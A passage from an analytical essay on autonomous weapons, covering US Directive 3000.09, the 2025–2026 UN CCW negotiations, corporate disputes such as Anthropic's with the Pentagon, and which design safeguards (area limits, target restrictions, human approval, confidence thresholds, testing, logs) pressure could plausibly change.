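- Designers had to include safeties, protection against tampering and hacking, and controls that a trained operator could readily understand.
- An armed drone that relied on an operator to choose its targets could not start choosing them itself when it lost its radio link.
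- After any change to the software, developers had to run tests again to confirm that the safety features still worked.

The rule on lost radio links is nearly the opposite of Spider's override. But an army could avoid the rule by classing the weapon as autonomous and putting it through senior review. The directive also specified no failure rate or number of tests, unlike the 1996 rules on mines.

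These design rules would be strong evidence that campaigning can improve technical safety if the campaign had caused them, but a Pentagon working group had been drafting the directive for many months before Human Rights Watch published its report. The department also had its own reason to worry about automated weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew.

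Human Rights Watch welcomed the directive with reservations in 2013. It called the policy a kind of moratorium because most new autonomous weapons needed special approval, but it objected that officials could waive the review.

### The revision of 2023 and the memo of 2026

The department reissued the directive on 25 January 2023 and kept its main requirements. The new text extended the rule on the intended time to also cover the intended area. It tied weapons that use AI to the department's 2020 principles on AI ethics, which include reliability and traceability, and set up a working group to advise the officials who review new weapons. It also loosened the policy by no longer requiring senior review for operator-supervised weapons that defend drones by attacking objects.

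Outside pressure might have contributed to the limit on area, since the ICRC had asked governments for such limits in 2021. But commanders also want weapons to stay where they send them, and officials presented the revision mainly as a clarification. Michael Horowitz, the political scientist whose opinion experiment Carpenter had criticised, then ran the Pentagon office responsible for the policy.

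On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memo on AI strategy. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) states that the memo "apparently" removed the requirement for appropriate levels of human judgment. That reading seems mistaken, because the requirement is in a 2023 directive that the memo did not amend. A contract that OpenAI signed with the department at the end of February still cited that directive as the governing policy.

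The memo did change how the department buys AI. It directed officials to use models without company restrictions that might limit lawful military uses, and to put "any lawful use" wording into AI contracts within 180 days. It also treated moving too slowly as a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not reliably do what its users intend. The memo removed no safety features from weapons, but it showed the people who buy and test AI that their superiors would rather they field an imperfectly aligned system than move too slowly.

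In June, President Trump signed a national security memorandum that gave the department 90 days to update the directive, according to a Washington Post account relayed by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua (谭, 2026, *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款*). By late September, the government had published no new version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argued that the department's definitions needed only an update.

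Meanwhile the department was preparing to use these weapons on a larger scale. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn. Two months later, Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that officials had received deadlines for setting it up.

### What campaigners now ask for

The campaign's demands have changed since 2012. Stop Killer Robots now wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or that nobody can meaningfully control, and regulates the rest. The ICRC has taken much the same position since 2021. Edwards (2026) reported in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots* that the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, also wants to ban weapons that target people and those whose effects people cannot adequately understand, predict or control.

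A ban on targeting people would affect engineers mainly by telling them what to leave out, such as a target profile that matches a human body. The demands for regulation would give them more to do. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the UN talks on 1 September, Bonnie Docherty asked governments to keep provisions on:

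- limits on the scale, target type, time, space and number of attacks
- assurances that only a person can change a weapon's targets or mission
- the ability to deactivate or neutralise the weapon
- weapons that are predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable
- the prevention of bias

All of these could lead to changes in hardware or software, although a commander can limit time and space by order alone. Stop Killer Robots also welcomed a group of measures that includes controls an operator can understand in its *Statement on Box V* (2026). In *Box IV* (2026), it asked governments to make the provisions on legal review and testing binding.

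Campaigners against mines and cluster munitions had refused to bargain over design in this way. Docherty even said that a ban on targeting people, which her organisation considers essential, could wait until formal negotiations. Article 36's *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* (2025) similarly called the missing ban critical for protecting civilians but still said governments should start negotiating. In 2011 campaigners had a cluster munition ban to protect from a weaker agreement. There is no such treaty on autonomous weapons, so campaigners risk less by accepting partial rules.

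### Where the UN draft's safety clauses came from

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons under the CCW since 2014, and an expert group has met since 2017. Many of the engineering ideas in these talks came from governments that opposed a treaty. In a 2018 working paper, the United States argued that autonomy could make war less harmful to civilians. Its examples included mechanisms that make a munition destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. The United States had made the same argument for its expiring landmines.

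In 2023 the United States, Britain and five other governments proposed draft articles that included limits on targets, duration and area. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records that the Group of Governmental Experts included the same limits in its report that year. But the United States wanted them treated as ways of applying existing law, not as new obligations.

At the end of 2023 governments told the expert group to write "elements of an instrument" by consensus, without deciding whether the result would be binding. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, combined the governments' proposals into a single draft and revised it after each round. In September 2025 Brazil told the group that 42 countries considered this draft a sufficient basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW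 GGE* (2026). In their joint paper (UN, 2025), these countries said the text had benefited from the "expert insights" of the ICRC and NGOs.

That acknowledgement is evidence that campaigners influenced the draft, though it does not specify which clauses. In one example, from a UN transcript of the final session, Singapore supported the ICRC's wording for a provision on risk.

The fullest published version is the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December. Its safety clauses are much less precise than those in the mine and cluster munition treaties. States "should" make sure that a weapon can be switched off in time "and/or" has a mechanism for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A radio command would satisfy that clause, even though an enemy could jam it. The testing clause calls for "realistic simulations" but sets no failure rate.

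The draft also suggested limiting the weapons to a defined perimeter and to military objects, which would protect people from attack if armies followed it. But this was only a recommendation, and the draft did not outright prohibit targeting people.

### A definition based on capability

Negotiators also had to decide which weapons the text would cover. According to a UN transcript, the chair explained on 4 September 2026 that this depends on whether a system is *capable* of identifying, selecting and engaging targets without an operator. The group had considered definitions based on a weapon's purpose or primary function but did not adopt them.

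Basing the rules on capability avoids the arguments that the words "specifically" and "primarily" allowed in the rules on lasers and mines. A government could not escape such rules by saying that it built a drone for some other job or normally keeps a person in charge.

The definition excludes weapons that attack a specific group of targets people have already chosen. The chair's example was a particular formation. A weapon counts as autonomous if personnel choose only a category, such as tanks, and the weapon selects which ones to attack. An engineer could use that distinction to decide which systems need the extra safeguards.

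Türkiye, a major drone exporter, accepted the text only with reservations. It said the references to control and human judgment created no new standard and did not require constant direct control of a weapon. It also said the report did not oblige countries to share source code or training data. Without access to either, an outside inspector would have to judge a targeting system from its behaviour in tests.

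### What governments removed in September 2026

The final session was due to end on 4 September. The chair proposed to "stop the clock" and continue in the evening, and the group adopted its report in the early hours of 5 September, officially still the 4th. According to the Washington Post account that Xinhua relayed, American and Russian diplomats rewrote much of the text on that last day, in a meeting closed to civil society observers, with the UN's cameras off. Each of the two delegations had about ten lawyers, nearly twice the number of diplomats in other delegations. Smaller delegations could not keep up with the changes.

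Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) lists the main cuts. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026) notes that a requirement for people to review AI-selected targets was also cut, and summarises the Washington Post's reporting.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Outcome in September 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Switching off | Timely deactivation "and/or" a self-destruct or similar mechanism | Not among the reported cuts |
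| Limits on use | Limits on target types, duration, area and number of attacks | Not among the reported cuts |
| Mission changes | No significant change by the weapon itself without a person | Apparently still in the text on the last evening |
| Testing | Testing and evaluation, with realistic simulations | Not among the reported cuts |
| Legal review | Review of new weapons and of major modifications | Still in the text on the last evening |
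| Reliability | No such words; a 2026 draft added "predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" | Removed |
| Design | Rules "must be taken into account" in design and development | Removed |
| Ethics | "Due regard" for ethical considerations | Removed |

The clauses on deactivation and on limits of time and area therefore probably survived in some form. The chair presented the report a week later at a preparatory meeting, transcribed in the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The chair said that the report still contained a broad range of measures to reduce risk, based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's expected effects. Austria complained at the same meeting that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute.

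The cuts affected the engineering provisions most. Without the references to design and development, a government could treat almost all the remaining text as advice to commanders. The wording on reliability was the closest the draft came to setting a standard for the weapon itself.

Singapore noted that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability they would have to meet, and the draft gave none. The objection to those words was reasonable, because without a number or a test, each army would judge whether its own weapons were reliable. The negotiators could have answered it by writing a standard, as their predecessors did for mines in 1996, but they deleted the words instead.

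The American position is odd because Directive 3000.09 already contained similar requirements, as the Washington Post pointed out about several of the deleted provisions. The United States would have had to change little in its weapons to follow them, so the difficulty of complying does not explain the objection. It may not have wanted other governments to hold it to rules that it could otherwise rewrite. With a revision of the directive under way, an international text might also have made it harder to loosen the rules at home.

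### The review conference of November 2026

The report went to the CCW's review conference in Geneva, held from 16 to 21 November. By then supporters of a treaty had a clear majority, but the counts measure different things. Human Rights Watch reported in September that 76 states wanted to move to negotiations. Seventy of them were CCW members, or 55 per cent of its 128 members. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives a higher figure from the middle of the conference. According to the legal news site Jurist, that figure includes states that were only open to negotiating an instrument. Edwards cites the campaign's larger count of 130 countries in favour of a binding instrument. Only about a dozen opposed one.

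Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how their proposal shrank. At the start of the week, it was a mandate to negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a majority backed it. A dozen states wanted to finish negotiating within a year.

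By Thursday evening, opponents had put every operative phrase in brackets, which mark disputed text. On Friday the draft referred to a "framework protocol", a term few delegates could define. This was changed to "an instrument containing binding and non-binding provisions", at first with a presumption that it would be a protocol, but that presumption was soon dropped. At about 2 a.m. on Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 they had been removed.

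The adopted mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The expert group will work on it in 2027 and 2028, and governments will decide only afterwards whether it should be binding. Any government, including Russia's and the United States', can still block the instrument.

Russia's reasons were partly procedural. Its head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept negotiations of any kind. At the September meeting, Russia had also argued that the laws of war already apply in full to weapons that use AI, that nobody had shown a need for preventive restrictions, and that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm that war does. It agreed that human control was important but wanted each state to decide what form that control should take.

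The United States preferred voluntary norms and, according to a Reuters report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) in March, shared Russia's view that existing law was enough. That argument is weak on design, because the laws of war require an attacker to distinguish civilians from soldiers but set no test procedure or time limit for a machine that does this. The American case for flexibility is stronger, because a standard written for the sensors of 2026 may become outdated, as the 1907 rules on contact mines did.

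The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, and his government called the result a "significant step forward" after more than ten years of talks. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate, and Stop Killer Robots criticised the delay. Both descriptions are fair, because the CCW had never before agreed to draft an instrument on these weapons, but the draft it will start from no longer includes its main references to engineering.

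Campaigners helped create the majority. They have lobbied these governments for 14 years, and the governments now use much of their language, including "human control", which is a change in norms. It is still unclear whether the majority will act without the CCW. Stop Killer Robots had advised governments in August to make a formal proposal of their own if consensus failed, and Løvold concluded that governments would have to pursue rules elsewhere, as the mine and cluster munition campaigns did. Like those bans, a treaty made outside the CCW would leave out several of the main owners of the weapons it covers.

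### Google and Project Maven

Companies and their staff have responded to pressure faster than governments. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven to use AI to analyse drone footage. Google supplied software that picked out objects such as vehicles. When employees learned of the contract in early 2018, more than 3,000 of them signed a letter saying that Google "should not be in the business of war", and about a dozen resigned.

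Google answered that its software only flagged images for people to review. That was a fair description, and Maven was not an autonomous weapon under any definition that governments use. The employees worried that the same software could later help choose targets. In June 2018 Google said it would not renew the contract when it expired in 2019. It then published AI principles that ruled out weapons whose main purpose is to injure people, and said it would keep working with the military in other areas.

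This pressure changed the company's behaviour within months, and the promise affected more than one contract. But the pressure did nothing to make Maven safer. The Pentagon turned to other suppliers, most prominently the data company Palantir, which in 2024 won a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of the project. Google's engineers lost any say over how the software flagged objects or how well it had to work.

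In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed the passage on weapons from its principles. Two senior executives, James Manyika and Demis Hassabis, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on technology that supports national security. The new principles still include references to human oversight, testing and international law. No treaty or statute had required the old pledge, so Google could drop it on its own.

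### The KAIST boycott

A shorter campaign in South Korea drew a quick response. In February 2018 the Korea Advanced Institute of Science and Technology (KAIST), a leading university, opened a centre for military AI with Hanwha Systems, part of the conglomerate that then made cluster munitions. In April more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced they would not work with KAIST until its president promised the centre would develop no autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

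The president, Sung-Chul Shin, gave that assurance almost at once, and the researchers ended the boycott within a week. Toby Walsh, the Australian computer scientist who organised it, called this a success.

The boycott won a promise from KAIST because the university needed the foreign collaborators it stood to lose. But the boycott may not have stopped anything, since Shin said that KAIST had never intended to develop such weapons. The centre stayed open, and nobody outside it could check whether the promise was kept. KAIST could agree without losing its partner because the researchers asked for human control over the weapons, not an end to military work.

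### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between the AI company Anthropic and the Pentagon dealt more directly with engineering. The department already used Anthropic's model Claude on its classified networks. The company's terms barred using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted the company to accept any lawful use, as the January memo directed.

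Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote on 26 February that fully autonomous weapons might one day prove critical to national defence, but that current AI models were not reliable enough to control them. He said the company had offered to work with the department on making them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted.

The Pentagon replied that it did not want to use Claude for either purpose, but objected to a supplier setting limits on lawful military operations. Elected governments are responsible for how wars are fought, and a commander cannot stop during an operation to check whether a company's terms allow the next step. This objection has some merit, since a private veto can serve bad causes as easily as good ones.

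But a manufacturer also knows things about its product that the buyer does not, and engineers commonly refuse to approve a part for loads it cannot bear. The department's own directive required it to test an autonomous weapon rigorously before fielding it. If Amodei was right about reliability, Claude would have failed that testing, and Anthropic's restriction would have made little difference to the department. The two sides disagreed more about who should decide whether a weapon was unreliable than about whether an unreliable weapon was acceptable.

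On 27 February the Pentagon rejected Anthropic's terms. Hegseth directed his department to designate the company a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that might endanger military systems. The department quickly signed a deal with Anthropic's competitor OpenAI. Human Rights Watch took the decision as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. Hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI had signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits, but the OpenAI contract went ahead.

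Anthropic sued in March. Later that month Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably illegal retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April a federal appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a separate designation made under another law. Both preliminary rulings concerned the government's power to punish a supplier, not what limits a military AI system must have.

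OpenAI accepted "any lawful use" but said its contract contained safeguards. Under the wording OpenAI published, the department may not use the company's models to direct autonomous weapons independently "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The contract also cites the directive's testing requirements. OpenAI would run its models only on remote servers, and argued that this would keep them out of fully autonomous weapons because those need software on board.

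Running the model on a remote server is a technical limit, and a stronger one than a promise, because a drone cannot keep using that model to choose targets after it loses its link to the server. While the link holds, however, remote hosting does not require a person to approve an attack.

The contractual limit depends on what the Pentagon's policy requires. OpenAI says the contract holds the department to the rules in force at signing, so a later, looser directive should not weaken the terms. But the 2023 directive requires only "appropriate" human judgment, which need not mean that a person approves each attack.

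## Which safety features of an autonomous weapon pressure could change

The drones over Ukraine are the best guide to which safety features an army keeps when it is fighting for survival. Both sides crash small drones into targets and use AI mostly for last-mile targeting. According to Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, the pilot flies by video and selects an object on the screen, such as a bunker or a soldier. If jamming cuts the link, the drone keeps heading for the object. Because a person has chosen the target, this drone is not an autonomous weapon. Valle (2026) reported in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina* that pilots still flew the drones by hand until the last stretch.

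Ukraine has gone further at least once, in about 2024, when its forces launched ten drones near Bakhmut with no link to an operator, according to UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?*. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone engineer, said they would kill everything they saw. People later flew other drones in and found that the ten had hit a couple of Russian soldiers and a truck. His statements are the only public evidence of the test. Ukraine's defence ministry now requires a person to verify targets in the final stage.

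Some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator, according to Kryzhanivska (2026) in *Ukraine Drone Brief*. Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December 2026 with drones that use autonomous guidance, but this guidance may only steer the drones, so the strike does not prove that they chose their own targets. In November, activists still said that armies had used drones that strike independently in only a few instances, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

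### How AI weapons differ from mines

Software can change after an inspection, whereas an inspector who takes a mine apart can be fairly sure that the same type of battery will be inside when a soldier buries it. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Ukrainian companies train small AI models on small datasets so that they can update them quickly. Updates can also remove functions. Videos from the operators of Russia's Lancet drone used to show a box that followed the target and a "target locked" notice. Breaking Defense reported that an independent analysis in February 2024 suggested Russia had switched this feature off.

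Inspectors could count missiles and read their serial numbers, but *The GPT Dilemma* (2024) points out that they would struggle to confirm which AI model a weapon is running. Monitoring large computing centres would not solve this, since *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) notes that small models may be enough for narrow military uses. One safety advantage of updates is that a developer who finds a dangerous error could correct it across a whole fleet in days, whereas the 1996 mine rules gave armies up to nine years to deal with old stock.

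An AI model's errors also depend on how closely its surroundings resemble its training data. The M85 submunition also did worse in Lebanon than on a Norwegian gravel field, but its failures left duds, whereas a targeting model in unfamiliar surroundings may attack the wrong thing. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* describes how snow can confuse a model that was not trained on it. An enemy can also provoke mistakes. After Ukraine's drone attack on Russian airfields, Russia repainted its aircraft and put tyres on them to make them harder to recognise. A Ukrainian officer said that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see, even though developers had trained the models on footage of Russian tanks. In a demonstration that the Kyiv Independent watched, light rain blurred a drone's camera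 and sent it off course for about 20 minutes.

Armies have a stronger reason to remove safeguards from drones than from mines, because enemies can jam drones. An army gains little by taking the battery limit out of a mine, and it may have to cross the minefield itself. But a drone that can finish its attack after losing its link is far more useful than one that can't. CSIS puts the success rate of Ukrainian drone strikes at around 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. In 2024 Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones, about 0.5 per cent of its production. Breaking Defense (2025) reported an estimate that Ukraine's military wanted AI guidance on at least half the drones it bought in 2025.

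The size of the gain is uncertain because CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers. A Ukrainian pilot told Euromaidan Press that AI targeting was "raw, unfinished tech" that struggled with vehicles on rough ground, and a manufacturer told Mezha much the same. But even doubling the hit rate would matter to an army short of soldiers.

### A search among 500 vehicles

Suppose an army sends a weapon into an area with 10 military and 490 civilian vehicles. The weapon recognises 95 per cent of the military vehicles, mistakes 2 per cent of the civilian ones for military, and can attack every vehicle it picks as a target. On average it picks 9.5 military vehicles (10 × 0.95) and 9.8 civilian ones (490 × 0.02). It classifies about 98 per cent of the vehicles correctly, yet 51 per cent of its targets are civilian.

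| Situation | Right targets | Wrong targets | Share wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 490 civilian vehicles, 2% mistaken | 9.5 | 9.8 | 51% |
| Better software: 1% mistaken | 9.5 | 4.9 | 34% |
| Smaller area: 49 civilian vehicles, 2% mistaken | 9.5 | 1.0 | 9% |
| Snow, full area: 80% recognised, 5% mistaken | 8.0 | 24.5 | 75% |
| Snow, smaller area: 80% recognised, 5% mistaken | 8.0 | 2.5 | 23% |

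Moving the search to a place with a tenth of the civilian traffic helps much more than halving the error rate. If *e* is the share of civilian vehicles the weapon mistakes for military ones, *C* the number of civilian vehicles, *r* the share of military vehicles it recognises and *M* their number, the share of its targets that are civilian is *eC* / (*eC* + *rM*). Cutting *C* to a tenth therefore has the same effect as cutting *e* to a tenth. To get the same result through software alone, engineers would have to reduce the error rate from 2 per cent to 0.2 per cent and keep it that low in snow.

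The smaller area only helps this much if it still contains the ten military vehicles, so the commander has to know roughly where they are. If the commander chose a tenth of the area at random, that tenth would contain on average one military vehicle and 49 civilian ones. The share of wrong targets would still be 51 per cent, though the weapon would attack about one civilian vehicle instead of ten.

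### Time and area limits

A Swedish drone that chose its own target and bombed it relied on a human-drawn map, according to Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*. Software can also use a map to limit where a drone attacks, by comparing the drone's position with a boundary someone drew before launch and blocking any attack outside it. A timer can similarly end the drone's search after a set time. The commander's choice of boundary is a limit on use, but the software that enforces it is a design feature.

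An enemy can fake satellite signals so that the drone miscalculates where its boundary is. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026) reports that Ukraine's defence ministry has described long-range drones that find their position by matching roads and rivers to stored satellite images. The same technique could keep a drone inside its boundary.

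An outsider can measure a drone's battery and work out the furthest it could fly, but can't see the boundary that a commander entered for a particular mission. If the army discloses that boundary, the position of the wreckage shows whether the drone stayed inside it. The limits hinder an attack on a known position only a little, but they hinder drones much more when they have to hunt for moving vehicles behind the front.

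American landmine policy is the closest precedent. The Pentagon kept the 30-day timer, while presidents twice restricted antipersonnel mines to Korea and twice lifted the restriction. Campaigners can therefore expect armies to build in geographic limits and timers, which armies want anyway to keep weapons where they send them. The size of the permitted area will depend on the war, and it accounted for nearly all the difference in the vehicle example.

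### Restricting the types of target

Engineers can limit the target profile to certain classes of object, such as tanks and radars, so that the weapon ignores everything else. People are the most important class to leave out. Kate Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that the software could tell a tank from a person, but that nobody had solved the problem of telling a soldier from a civilian. A weapon limited to tanks does not need to make that distinction among people on foot.

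ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) asks that targets be further limited to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks and warships. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how they are used. A civilian bus that carries troops in the morning may be carrying schoolchildren by the time the weapon strikes, whereas a tank remains a military object. Earlier versions of the UN draft included this restriction, but negotiators had dropped it by August 2026.

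Testers could drive buses past a weapon and put dummies in front of it to check that it attacks neither, but a weapon that passes may still attack people after an update. If a drone killed people on foot, investigators could not tell from the wreckage whether a pilot had selected them. A rule against autonomous attacks on people would barely limit a force that wants to stop tanks, but it would matter more in Ukraine, where soldiers on foot are among the main targets.

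The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people uses the Mine Ban Treaty's words "presence, proximity or contact", and that treaty's history is the obvious guide to how the ban would fare. Most governments accepted the treaty, but five of those closest to Russia left when they felt threatened. A rule against targeting people would probably win broad support among countries that do not expect to need such weapons, and would be weakest where armies are already fighting with drones. A rule limiting targets to objects that are military by nature has less stigma behind it, since few people feel as strongly about an attack on a bus as about a child on a minefield, and it would need a sympathetic defence ministry.

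### Self-neutralisation after a failed attack

A drone that finds no target still carries its explosive when the battery runs low. Its designers can make it fly back, blow up over empty ground, or switch off its fuse. They also have to plan for a crash that breaks the electronics. An electronic fuse that needs power to fire will stop working on its own once its charge leaks away, as a battery-powered mine does when its battery runs out.

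CSIS reports that Ukrainian units often used eight or nine drones per target before AI guidance, and one or two with it. Some of the drones that missed or never arrived must have fallen with live warheads. Better guidance reduces the number that fall this way, even without pressure from campaigners.

Outsiders can check this feature better than any of the others. An inspector can open the fuse, and deminers can count what remains on the ground. It adds a small part and some weight, and armies have their own reason to want it. CSIS notes that an enemy can copy captured drone hardware within weeks, so an army would rather its lost drones destroyed themselves.

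The 1996 mine rules and the M85 both suggest that self-destruction is the safety feature pressure is most likely to change, but that it will work less well than its makers promise. About a tenth of the M85s at the Lebanese sites became duds despite their self-destruct delay. A rule requiring self-destruction would also be hard to apply to troops who attach improvised explosives to small drones near the front, as Ukrainian units do.

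### Human approval and the abort link

When jamming cuts the radio link, a weapon that needs a person to approve each attack cannot fire, while one whose operator can only call off an attack goes ahead. An army can truthfully describe either arrangement as human control.

Last-mile targeting falls between the two. A person chooses the target, but may be unable to call off the attack afterwards. CSIS reports that recognition ranges have grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and up to 2 kilometres in good conditions. At 100 kilometres an hour, a drone covers 300 metres in 11 seconds, 1 kilometre in 36 seconds and 2 kilometres in 72 seconds. A longer range therefore leaves more time for a civilian to approach the target after the last human decision.

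Spider is the closest historical case, and it offers some encouragement because the Army removed the mode that let it fire without an operator after Congress objected. But Spider sat in the ground near the soldiers who controlled it, and the Army was about to send it to Afghanistan, where the enemy was presumably not jamming much. Even so, C4ISRNet noted that human control made Spider much more labour-intensive than a mine and dependent on battlefield networks. Human control would probably be harder to keep on a drone over eastern Ukraine, where jamming is constant and Ukraine is short of people.

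On that evidence, pressure could protect human approval in peacetime purchases, but not for long in a war with heavy jamming. According to *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (Kakissis, 2026), Volodymyr Zelenskyy has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027. Ukraine's own rule is some evidence the other way, since the ministry has kept human verification during such a war, though it has military reasons to do so. Sources told Euromaidan Press that many Ukrainians worried about autonomous drones hitting their own side, and the Kyiv Independent reported that Ukraine would not soon let long-range drones pick their own targets, because they spend so long over Russian cities.

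Some weapons can also keep their control link despite jamming. Some drones in Ukraine trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio interference cannot disrupt, although the cable has its own limits. In 2007 the Senate committee took a similar approach when it moved Spider's funding into research on controlling it from further away. Campaigners might achieve more by asking for better links than by asking armies to accept that a jammed weapon is useless.

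Proving to another country that a weapon needs human approval is much harder than building it that way. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that states may wish to use special hardware to prove this about their drones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a judgement that the most demanding checks on AI systems, including short-notice inspections and destructive testing of hardware, are not yet feasible. Nobody can inspect how carefully an operator thinks. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that operators nearly always come under pressure to defer to the machine.

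### The confidence threshold

A targeting model scores each object on how closely it resembles a target, and the weapon attacks only objects above a set score. Merlin Hipp, whose German company Lancelot Systems works with Ukraine, showed Euromaidan Press a screen on which nearby Russian vehicles scored up to 90 per cent and more distant ones scored less. Developers have to check against real cases how many of the objects scoring 90 per cent really are Russian vehicles, because the share need not be 90 per cent and can change with the weather.

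Raising the threshold reduces mistakes but makes the weapon miss more targets. In the vehicle example, suppose a stricter setting cuts mistakes from 2 to 0.2 per cent and recognition from 95 to 70 per cent. The weapon would pick seven right targets and about one wrong one, so 12 per cent of its targets would be wrong instead of 51 per cent. But three military vehicles would escape, compared with an average of 0.5 before. A commander facing a tank attack may prefer the lower threshold.

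The confidence threshold may be the easiest feature to change and the hardest to see from outside. It is one number in the software, and a soldier could alter it between flights without leaving a trace on the weapon. NATO's 2009 rules on air strikes in Afghanistan are the nearest equivalent, because they also governed how sure a commander had to be before attacking. Stanley McChrystal tightened them after civilian deaths began to threaten the war effort, and air strikes killed fewer civilians. This suggests that documented deaths can lead a commander to raise the threshold when he has his own reasons to care. But while the United Nations could count civilian deaths in Afghanistan, it would be difficult to show that a drone attacked at a confidence score of 70 when the rules required 90.

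### Test evidence

Germany's military procurement office announced in November 2026 that two attack drones had passed live-fire trials and could reach troops before the end of the year (Höller, 2026, *German attack drones pass live-fire tests*). A live-fire trial can show that a drone hits what its crew aims at, but for an autonomous weapon, what else the weapon would attack matters more. The success rates quoted from Ukraine do not measure this, because they count hits and leave out mistaken targets.

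Measuring mistakes takes a different test from measuring duds, but testers again need about 300 trials without a failure to show an error rate below 1 per cent, in this case with 300 civilian vehicles. That result would apply only to similar conditions. To cover five kinds of weather and four landscapes, they would need 6,000 vehicles across 20 combinations, and they would have to repeat the work after any update that affected targeting. They could run much of this cheaply on recorded video, but they would learn little from summer video about how the weapon performs in snow. For this reason, the ICRC asks in its working paper for tests in "realistic and variable" environments.

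Sales demonstrations are a poor substitute for independent trials. UNITED24 Media cites success rates as high as 95 per cent for Ukrainian interceptor drones with AI assistance. Lange (2026), who tests such systems, wrote that even at the end of 2026 most demonstrations of interceptors bring down few target drones or none. That is one practitioner's opinion, and the two statements could both be true if Ukraine's trained crews do better than salespeople. Buyers cannot find out without independent trials.

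Testing takes money and time but doesn't deprive an army of any weapon, so pressure has a fair chance of changing it. Press reports of failures in the M85 submunition, for example, prompted Norway to run a larger trial of it. A numerical standard is weak if the weapon's owner measures compliance and can waive it. The Pentagon cancelled the deadline for its 1 per cent failure standard for submunitions when the deadline became inconvenient. Campaigners would do best with governments that are buying autonomous weapons from abroad and have no reputation to protect. SIPRI's summary of its research, on the UNODA page for the 2026 talks, describes procurement as the stage at which states specify how people and machines interact and carry out legal reviews.

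### Logs and incident reports

A log would record the weapon's sensor data, the score it assigned to what it detected, its position and its software version. Article 36 (2025) wants the UN text to keep "traceability", which requires records of this kind. An attack drone destroys its own memory when it works properly, so it has to transmit the record before impact. Jamming can stop that, so the log is most likely to be missing where the weapon acted most independently. In the test near Bakhmut nobody could watch the drones' video, and the Ukrainians had to fly in other drones to see what the first ones had hit.

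Armies have a reason to collect as much footage as they can, because they can use it to train the next model. Ukraine already stores huge amounts in its battle management systems. Sharing it with outsiders is riskier, because an enemy could learn from a record of mistakes how to cause them. The UN draft of December 2025 called only for "internal mechanisms" to investigate and report incidents that might break the law. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, dates from about two years after the event.

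Civil society pressure will probably get autonomous weapons to record logs. It may get those logs published for weapons that police use at home, and for the rare strike that becomes a scandal. Northern Ireland's police had to report every baton round they fired to an ombudsman, but their government was answerable to the people they fired at. Armies are seldom answerable to the people they fire at, and the Pentagon has stopped funding its new civilian harm database.

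### Predictions by feature

| Feature | Can an outsider check it? | Military cost | Closest case | Likely result of pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time and area limits | Battery and range, yes; the boundary for one mission, no | Low against known positions, higher when hunting | US landmine policy | Armies build the function and widen the limits in war |
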